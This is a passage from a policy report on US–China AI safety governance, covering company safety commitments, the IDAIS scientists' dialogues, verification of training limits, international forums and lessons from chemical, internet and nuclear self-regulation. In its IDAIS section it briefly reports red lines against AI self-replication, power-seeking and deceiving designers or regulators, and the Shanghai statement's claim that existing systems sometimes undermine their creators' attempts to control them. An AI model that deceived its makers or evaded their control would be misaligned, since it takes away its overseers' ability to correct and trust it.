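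The comparison with rivals creates a less obvious weakness. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 70 on a test of hacking ability, while the strongest open model scores 60 and the leading closed model 85. DeepSeek's model is at L2 and needs the extra analysis. If another company then releases an open model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis, although it is as capable as before. This is partly reasonable, because one more downloadable model adds little danger if a stronger one is already available. But the least careful developer of open models can then lower the requirements for DeepSeek.

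It is unclear how much the 2024 commitments contributed to the policy. The policy's four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and "systemic risk" is the term used in the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek may therefore have had European law in mind at least as much as its earlier promise. Competition could soon test the policy. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

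Other Chinese developers are becoming more cautious too. MiniMax held back some abilities from the public version of its M4 model after finding that the model could break modern encryption schemes and attack the company's own systems, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax planned to offer those abilities only to selected Chinese research institutions. It had promised at Seoul to make this kind of decision. The account relies on the company's own statements.

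### What happened to Zhipu

The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, less than eight months after the company signed the Seoul commitments and about a month before its framework was due. The US government accused the company of helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. The decision had nothing to do with whether Zhipu kept its safety promises, and there is no sign that signing made the listing more likely.

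But signing did not protect Zhipu either. Its experience suggests that a Chinese company would be naive to hope that accepting the same rules as OpenAI and Google will help it to be seen abroad as a responsible developer, and perhaps make foreign restrictions less likely. The listing also makes it harder for American companies to discuss unpublished safety work with Zhipu, so it gained less from signing than other signatories did.

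Despite the listing, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments about three weeks later. They may have agreed to sign before the listing, and they could still hope to impress customers and governments outside the United States. No company has signed since, so the listing alone doesn't explain why no other Chinese company has.

Zhipu's later models also raise the question of how much its signature meant. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the model's ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST judged Zhipu's model the most capable open model for cyber tasks released up to then.

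Under the Seoul text, Zhipu should not have released the model if the risk exceeded its own threshold. Unless Zhipu publishes that threshold and its test results, nobody outside the company can tell whether it broke the promise, set a very high threshold or never set one. The release could also weaken DeepSeek's policy, because a stronger open model raises the level below which DeepSeek can skip its extra analysis.

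The United States could restore some incentive to sign without removing Zhipu from the list. For example, it could make it easier for listed companies to get licences for exchanging safety tests if they publish a framework and let outsiders evaluate their models. That would reward safety work while keeping the restrictions on chips and other technology. The idea is politically difficult because American officials would have to accept that some of the information might also help Zhipu improve its models.

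### Whether parallel promises create a shared norm

The two sets of promises have already produced some shared safety norms. Developers in both countries now accept, at least publicly, that they should test a model before release, make someone responsible for safety and tell users about the model's limits. A company that openly refused to do any of these would be rejecting a practice its competitors in both countries have endorsed.

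Withholding a dangerous model costs the developer money and helps any competitor that does not do the same. The Seoul signatories promised to withhold such models, but the Chinese text does not include this commitment. The policies at DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that practice in China is moving towards the Seoul commitments, but they are recent, and each company wrote its own rules, so two companies with "red lines" may still disagree about whether a particular model crosses one.

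Developers also need reason to believe that their rivals will hold back. According to Ma, Dario Amodei argued in December 2026 that the American industry should not pause unless a global move included China. A Chinese executive could make the same argument about the United States. Neither side can learn much about the other from the existing promises, because American companies send confidential details to Washington, Chinese companies deal with their own ministry, and both publish only what they choose.

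Singer saw the commitments as a temporary measure that companies could adopt while their governments failed to agree. They have been useful in that way. A Chinese developer that wants to write a safety framework now has a dozen foreign examples to copy, and the three companies on both lists could explain each side's expectations to the other. None of this requires a joint organisation or the US government's permission.

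A joint organisation would be more useful for comparing what companies do. It could list which developers have published a framework, ask them to report results in the same form, and let a company raise a suspected breach by another before abandoning its own restraint. The OECD launched a reporting tool in February 2025 that does some of this, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google agreed to use it, according to MLex. But companies use it to report against a code written by the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. A register that Chinese developers would use probably needs a host that both governments accept. It could start by simply listing the date each company published its framework.

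## Scientists' dialogues and international forums that include China

It is politically far easier for scientists from rival countries to meet than for companies to set up a joint organisation. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior researchers from China and the West to write joint statements on the worst risks of advanced AI. They are the best-known unofficial dialogue in the field, meaning that the participants do not speak for their governments.

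Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, who as Baidu's president had supported the company's membership of the Partnership on AI. The Safe AI Forum, a US-based non-profit, organises the meetings with local partners. The fifth meeting took place in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

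### What the five statements ask for

| Meeting | Subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Unacceptable risks from advanced AI | An international process for coordinating on AI, and at least a third of developers' AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines | Limits on five kinds of dangerous ability or behaviour |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements between states, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
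| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their makers | Compulsory safety testing, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Joint prevention by states, better protection of infrastructure, and stronger safeguards on frontier models |

The Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, is the most specific. One of its red lines is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The others concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these.

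Some of these lines are much easier to test than others. A developer can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it can copy itself. The line on power forbids a system to increase its influence "unduly", and careful evaluators could disagree about what that means. The line on self-improvement has a large exception, because a company can approve of its AI systems doing most of its research without crossing it.

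By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists had moved from discussing possible dangers to citing evidence that existing systems sometimes undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for an international body to coordinate standards and verification for the red lines. Signatories of the narrower London statement warned that within a year, criminals and other non-state groups with little technical skill would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states now have. Zhipu released its open model with strong hacking abilities about three months after Tsinghua's report of the meeting.

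### Who takes part

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who works on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the first four statements.

Several Chinese signatories work for companies that build large models. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. Western developers are less well represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed twice, but no signatory of the first four statements listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

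Access to governments is uneven too. The scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company heads in Beijing and Shanghai, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 Shanghai conference, reports that Hinton also met officials privately. IDAIS's summaries describe a meeting in Venice with policymakers, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, but mention no serving American official. The dialogues therefore seem to convey Western scientists' concerns to the Chinese government better than they convey Chinese scientists' concerns to the American government.

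### Whether anyone acted on the statements

No government or company appears to have formally adopted an IDAIS statement. In October 2026, about 400 researchers were still asking for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Participants in the Shanghai meeting had asked for something similar 15 months earlier.

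The dialogues may have influenced companies, but this is hard to show. Two months after Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines, Zhipu became the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit. Kai-Fu Lee attended the session where the scientists presented the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, and his company, 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments the following year. But ByteDance never signed them, although its head of research had signed the red lines in Beijing. The dialogues may simply have attracted executives who already cared about safety and were more likely to sign the Seoul commitments anyway.

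Zhipu's case is less encouraging. Its chief executive, Zhang, endorsed a red line against AI systems that can carry out serious cyberattacks by themselves, but the company later released the weights of a model that comes close to that line. Zhang had signed as an individual, and the statement gave nobody the right to ask for an explanation.

Some observers think the dialogues have influenced the Chinese government. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for constantly refined measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has reason to look for such signals. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also calls for AI to always remain under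 human control. But China had used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, about two weeks before the first dialogue met, so it is very unlikely to have come from the scientists.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, the body behind the revised Chinese company commitments, is a better example of the dialogues' influence. Researchers at Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence founded it in February 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. People from all three institutions had signed IDAIS statements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the association's creation a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and an example of how safety ideas spread between political systems. Carnegie also warns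 that the association must serve China's push for economic development, which could limit its work on frontier dangers. Those ideas also reached China through many contacts besides IDAIS, so the dialogues deserve only part of the credit.

### From unofficial talks to an incident channel

Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua and a leading participant in unofficial US–China talks. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the planned talks one of the summit's most important results, but warns that competition over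 chips, talent and military uses leaves them vulnerable to suspicion about each side's intentions.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes reported that a week later neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

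Unofficial talks seem to have prepared the way. The two founders of AI Safety Connect, a group that works closely with the United Nations, had long urged both countries to set up such a channel. In Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), they called it a positive first step and said they were discussing with Chinese and American colleagues how the two countries' laboratories could report incidents to each other. Yuyuan Tantian belongs to China's state broadcaster, which had an interest in presenting the summit as productive, but its account is plausible because it credits a little-known foreign group with an idea the Chinese government could have claimed.

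A warning channel requires little of either government because each decides what to report, and neither has to slow down its companies or let anyone inspect them. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, found that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite accusations of AI theft. Xiao and several American researchers also support cooperation to prevent terrorists from misusing AI. Both governments would lose from a terrorist attack using AI, so neither gives up an advantage by helping to stop one.

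### Why the 2026 calls to slow down need verification

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In such research, AI systems do much of the work that produces their successors. More than 1,300 people signed the letter, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

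Dario Amodei followed in September with an essay calling for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call. In November Amodei proposed legislation for American frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves.

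The US government could enforce most of this at home without consulting China, but the waiting period is harder to sustain alone. If a Chinese developer is six months behind and keeps working while an American one waits 90 days, the lead shrinks to about three months, and a second wait eliminates it. This assumes that the American company makes no progress while it waits, which is too pessimistic, but its lead would still shrink. A country with a short lead will not accept many such waits unless it can confirm that its rival is waiting too.

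Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that trust is unnecessary if both sides agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Restraint is rational when each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. The two-developer example from the start of this report can be used to estimate roughly how much confidence is enough.

There, both sides earn 3 a period by keeping a safety norm, a cheat earns 5 while its rival keeps the norm, and both earn 1 once the norm collapses. Suppose that a check catches a breach with probability *q* in each period. The value of cheating, *V*, is then 5 now, plus next period either the start of the punishment or another chance to cheat:

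$$V = 5 + \delta\left[\frac{q}{1-\delta} + (1-q)V\right].$$

Keeping the norm is worth 3/(1 − δ). Setting that at or above *V* and simplifying gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

With certain detection the threshold is 0.5, as before, and with no detection it is 1. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, each needs only an 11 per cent chance of catching the other in each period to make the other's restraint worthwhile. If each side counts half of the other's gain as its own loss, as a rival state might, the required chance rises to 39 per cent. If each counts all of it as a loss, even certain detection would not make restraint worthwhile.

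Imperfect verification can therefore support an agreement, but states need much better checks than companies do. The example leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. An incident channel would help, because a government could ask about a suspicious sign before retaliating.

### Three ways to check a promise

In November 2026, 12 researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The paper draws on lessons from past cooperation and examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, the goal "We develop AI responsibly" could become the claim "We did no training run above this size between March and May."

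They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The methods vary in maturity, they write, and finding arrangements acceptable to both the United States and China will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies. They also want the two countries to develop the tools in a way that both can trust, because neither side's inspectors would rely on a monitoring device that only the other side's engineers had examined.

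Other work on verification suggests what each approach might look like for a limit on training.

| Approach | Possible method | What the rival would learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors, auditors and protected whistleblowers | Potentially a great deal, including plans and unreleased models | Anything that staff hide or inspectors cannot visit |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence that a particular computation took place | Ideally only the answer to the agreed question | Computers that the developer never declared |
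| Infrastructure | Monitoring of chips, network traffic and electricity | The location, size and activity of data centres | Small or scattered sites, and what a permitted computer is being used for |

Proof-based methods reveal the least information. Lawfare describes how one country could run an agreed program on its private data and show the other the result, with evidence that it had run the right program on the right data. The second country would learn whether a model had passed a test without seeing the model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* recommends the same principle for verification generally, with each side checking a narrow set of claims while model weights, training data and customer data stay private. It also advises combining technical tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Each method misses different things, so anyone cheating would have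 to evade all of them.

Large training runs are easier to find than small ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and one chip completes 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Finishing a forbidden run in 60 days would take about 48,000 chips, which would draw 67 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. A developer willing to spend a year on the run would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres. However, a model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished.

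*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines growth in computing power, which makes any fixed limit less useful over time. If chips become twice as powerful, the year-long run needs only half as many, 4,000. Better training methods have a similar effect, because a run below the limit can then produce a model that once required a run above it. Negotiators would need to agree in advance on how to lower the limit, or renegotiate it every year or so.

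*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which offers the closest precedent, reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI development would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators managed. The preparations are affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could quickly complete if they later wanted to. China never joined the American–Soviet treaties that limited nuclear missiles, but it has accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022) reviews the country's thinking and practice in more detail.

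*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that even on pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could check rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements would work with existing hardware, while others would need large investments. The wait of a few years is the main difficulty for people who want to slow AI research now. IFP therefore recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures before either side agrees to any limit.

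Rivals can also share research on verification fairly safely. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) judged verification methods and shared protocols suitable for cooperation because joint work on them is less likely to spread dangerous abilities or sensitive information. American export rules are also unlikely to hinder this work if the researchers publish their results.

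### Governments' forums, with and without China

The official bodies that discuss AI have mostly included either China or the leading Western countries, with few exceptions.

| Forum | Started | China | United States | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | No | Yes | Expert studies, now under the OECD |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | No | Yes | Joint work on testing AI models |
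| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Yes | Yes, at working level | Discussion open to every UN member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed July 2026 | Yes, as founder and host | No | International cooperation and governance |

The Global Partnership on AI began with 15 members, all of them democracies or close partners of democracies. The network of safety institutes brings together government bodies that test models, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. China is not a member, though the network would be the natural place to compare test methods with China's new association. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name by June 2025, and the network did the same by December, according to China Focus.

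The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the first platform with a General Assembly mandate where governments and other groups discuss AI governance together, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The Partnership on AI used the occasion to announce its Progress Hub.

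The main result was a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and skills. Most other groups put safety first. A forum in which every country has a voice will probably spend much of its time on what most countries want, and few of them have a frontier developer to regulate. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

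China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global names Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia and Cuba, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. At most one founder outside Africa and Asia is therefore unnamed, so the organisation has practically no Western members.

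The organisation is an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system, though its agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter. Countries normally ratify an agreement through their own legal procedures after signing it, so the signing ceremony alone gave the organisation few means to act. It could eventually help Chinese safety practices spread to countries that use Chinese models, but it cannot settle what American and Chinese developers expect of each other, because only one of the two countries is a member.

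Britain has proposed working through the G20. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and several founders of the Shanghai organisation, and it is much smaller than the UN. Its members decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block any provision it disliked. Independent checks are the subject most likely to add something new, since the other three resemble promises that companies in both countries have already made.

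### Do unofficial talks help, or do they replace harder ones?

Supporters of unofficial dialogues argue that these meetings preserve knowledge and trust when governments are not talking. The timing of the IDAIS meetings supports this argument. IDAIS met in Venice and Shanghai during the two years without official talks on AI, and experts in both countries had specific proposals ready when those talks resumed.

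The meetings also expose misunderstandings that could cause a formal agreement to fail. Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". An American might take a promise about AI 安全 to mean preventing loss of control, while a Chinese official might mean preventing attacks on computer systems. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the American side tends to worry about catastrophe and the Chinese side about concrete harms from AI in use. IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, so its participants must agree on wording that means the same thing in both.

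It is harder to demonstrate that the dialogues build trust. The scientists who attend already believe in cooperation, and their good relations do not show that the Chinese military or the American Congress trusts anyone more. Yuyuan Tantian reports that Chinese researchers are also scarce in the wider Western safety community, even though its members can hardly discuss AI governance without discussing China.

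As critics say, these dialogues bind no one. The scientists called for red lines in Beijing in 2024 and again in Shanghai in 2025, when they added that outsiders should be able to verify compliance. No government gave the first set legal force between the two meetings. Participants can sign a statement and return the next year even if their company ignores it.

There is less support for the further criticism that unofficial talks let governments avoid harder ones. There is no sign that officials used the scientists' meetings as a reason not to hold their own. The official talks lapsed during a change of American president and a worsening dispute over technology, which are enough to explain the gap. They then resumed with a proposal that people outside government had promoted. A more realistic danger is that the governments will now settle for the proposals that are easiest for them to accept.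 An incident channel lets both claim progress on AI safety while each waits for the other to raise inspections.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to start talking regularly before an emergency forces them to. Regular official meetings would also give officials a place to take up the scientists' work. The Safe AI Forum could make its own meetings harder to ignore by opening each one with a public list of earlier requests, showing which governments and companies had acted on them and which of the signatories' own employers had not.

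## Evidence from older bodies: chemicals, internet companies and nuclear power

AI consortia have existed for about ten years, which is too short a time to tell which of their norms will last. The Partnership on AI does not inspect its members, but some older bodies in other industries have tried stricter methods. American chemical companies began by grading themselves and later brought in auditors. A group of internet companies lets outside assessors examine how they respond when governments demand censorship or users' data. Nuclear operators send engineers into one another's plants, even when their governments are hostile to each other.

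| Body | Who checks members | Who sees the findings | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, at first | The companies themselves | The trade association | Offers of help, and expulsion in theory |
| Responsible Care, since 2005 | Approved outside auditors | The company, which reports its status to the association | The association's disciplinary process |
| Global Network Initiative | Independent assessors | The board, while the public gets a summary | Recommendations |
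| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Engineers from other operators | The plant and WANO | Follow-up and expert help |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in the United States | Teams led by the institute | The operator and the institute | Dearer insurance, or a report to the regulator |

### A chemical safety programme without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, and only people who lived near a plant distinguished between companies. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

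The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for the results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A decade later the association had not expelled any company for falling short, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another.

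King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked anyway. American law requires factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals to report what they release, so the researchers could compare members with non-members without relying on the association. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

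The researchers tracked 246 chemicals and weighted each by how small a spill triggers an emergency response. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much pollution each plant would normally release that year, given its size and type, and scored it by how far above or below that estimate it was. Without this step, members would have scored worse simply because they were large.

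Members started out dirtier than similar companies. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members kept to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, by drawing campaigners' attention to them.

None of King and Lenox's tests showed that membership sped up improvement, but their finding that members did worse is less certain. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier.

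### Why companies with poor records join

Dirty companies have more to gain than clean ones from joining a voluntary programme. They can learn cheap improvements that better-run competitors made years ago. They are also more likely to face lawsuits and protests, and membership offers some protection against both. After a leak, for example, a company's lawyers can argue that it followed accepted practice. If outsiders cannot see what each member does, the programme also hides the worst performers, because all members display the same badge. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen".

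Economists call this adverse selection. Moral hazard can follow, in which a company makes less effort once the badge has eased the pressure on it. Lenox later discussed both as challenges to self-regulation, along with free riding by companies that benefit from an industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

The data support only part of this account. All members of the trade association had to adopt Responsible Care, so most of the 130 companies must have joined the association before the programme existed and cannot have joined to hide behind it. King and Lenox also found little difference between later entrants and existing members, and no sign that clean companies were leaving. The study is therefore better evidence that unenforced membership fails to improve poor performers than that it attracts them. An AI consortium should still expect developers with weak safety practices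 to be tempted to join, since they gain the same standing from membership as careful ones.

### What outside auditors changed

King later wrote for the Tuck School of Business that the industry at first resisted these findings but then responded constructively. It changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a system for disciplining and helping companies that failed to comply. Certification by an outside auditor became compulsory in 2005.

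The association is now called the American Chemistry Council. Under its rules, auditors visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its sites, according to the council's *Understanding a Management System Approach*. They read policies and records, watch people work and interview staff, according to its *Illustrating Progress & Performance*. A national accreditation board supervises the auditing firms.

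King thought the reforms had helped, and reported that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste. Longer records are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the 2005 change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

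The most likely explanation is that the auditors check whether a company has a working management system and follows its own rules, but those rules need not set a level of pollution. A company can therefore pass without polluting less. An auditor of AI developers would face the same problem if it checked only whether a company had followed its own safety framework.

The programme may have done better on accidents before audits began. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Over the same period, membership appears to have raised toxic pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. These results could both be right, because an explosion damages the company's own plant, which gives managers a reason to learn how to prevent one, while much of the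 harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI developers should be more willing to share fixes for attacks on their models than to accept limits that mainly protect other people.

The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that since 2017 its members have cut greenhouse gas intensity by 14 per cent and sulphur oxide intensity by 39 per cent. These figures do not establish that the programme caused the cuts, because members' emissions also fell in the 1990s, when companies outside the programme were improving faster. King reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears, which benefited shareholders but could have happened without any change in the danger.

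### How assessors review internet companies

Companies, human rights groups, academics and investors set up the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008, after Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities account details that helped to convict a journalist, Shi Tao, and Google had launched a censored search engine in China. Members promise to protect free expression and privacy when governments put pressure on them.

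Independent assessors examine each company every two or three years, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment Toolkit* (2025). They read internal documents, interview staff and look at how the company handled particular cases. If a government had ordered a company to hand over a critic's emails, for example, an assessor might ask who received the order, whether a lawyer checked it and whether the company tried to narrow it.

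The assessors then write a report on the company. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, a committee makes an initial decision and the full board makes the final one. The board decides whether the company is "making a good faith effort" to carry out the principles, "with improvement over time".

In the 2021–22 round, assessors conducted 114 interviews and studied 88 cases at 11 companies, or about ten interviews and eight cases per company, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*. Google alone receives many thousands of government demands a year, so a sample this small can show how its procedures work but not how often they fail.

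The board discussed the 11 companies at five review meetings in that round, according to the Global Network Initiative (2023), but much of the evidence it saw remains confidential. The public receives only a joint report and summaries of cases. This secrecy is reasonable, since a company that described how it resisted a government's order could expose its local staff to retaliation. It also means that outsiders have to trust the board's judgement.

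### Nobody has publicly failed

*GNI Assessment Finds ICT Companies Protect User Privacy and Freedom of Expression* (Hickok, 2014) reports that the board of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) found all three companies in the first round, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, compliant. The board reached the same conclusion about the five companies in the second round (Global Network Initiative, 2016) and all 11 in 2021–22, so all 19 assessments in these rounds were passes. *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) describes progress at another 11 companies in 2018–19 and notes that the board may recommend changes to a company.

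It is therefore unclear what would happen to a company that did very badly in an assessment. The companies that agree to let assessors in may be the ones that take the principles seriously. But the test is also lenient, because a company that starts from a low level can pass by improving. A board that includes the companies' own representatives may hesitate to fail a member whose departure would weaken the body.

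Assessment probably improves companies' procedures, since a manager who expects an assessor to read a file in two years has a reason to handle it properly. But a pass doesn't show that members resist more government demands than non-members do. Testing that would require a comparison like King and Lenox's, and no public register lists every secret order the way the register required by American law lists factories' emissions.

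All the companies in these four rounds have their headquarters in the United States or Europe. They do not include Apple, Amazon or any Chinese company, although disputes over China led to the initiative. A Chinese platform could hardly promise to resist its own government's demands and let foreign assessors inspect the results. GNI can therefore influence how Western companies respond to Beijing's demands, but it cannot influence the companies that serve most Chinese users.

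The initiative has also begun to work on AI. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026), written by its director, compares four recent open letters on AI oversight, one of them from a project that GNI helps to lead. All four letters treat independent oversight as essential, but few people signed more than one. GNI's experience suggests that any scheme the signatories agree on should specify in advance what the public will learn about a company that fails.

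### How nuclear operators review each other

Nuclear operators from the Soviet bloc and the West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Every organisation that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The association has regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, a coordinating office in London and a newer office in Shanghai.

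Ingemar Engkvist described WANO's reviews in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* when he was its chief executive. An international team of 15 to 20 people spends two or three weeks at a plant and examines every aspect of safety. The team looks for gaps between the plant's practice and the best in the world, not for breaches of national law. It leaves recommendations, and WANO later checks whether the plant has an effective plan to carry them out.

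Plants traditionally had a full review every four years and a follow-up after two. WANO decided this was too slow, and now also collects about 60 indicators from each reactor every quarter, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. One indicator is whether the maintenance backlog is growing, which can reveal trouble before anything breaks. Members also report equipment failures and other events to a database that all of them can read.

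WANO keeps its findings confidential so that staff will discuss their weaknesses without fear of bad publicity or interference from regulators. Operators can still advertise good results. For example, Russia's floating nuclear plant announced in Atom Media's *The World's Only Floating Nuclear Power Plant Completes Scheduled WANO Moscow Center* that 13 international experts had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. Plants that do badly have no reason to publicize their results, so published reviews will look better than typical ones.

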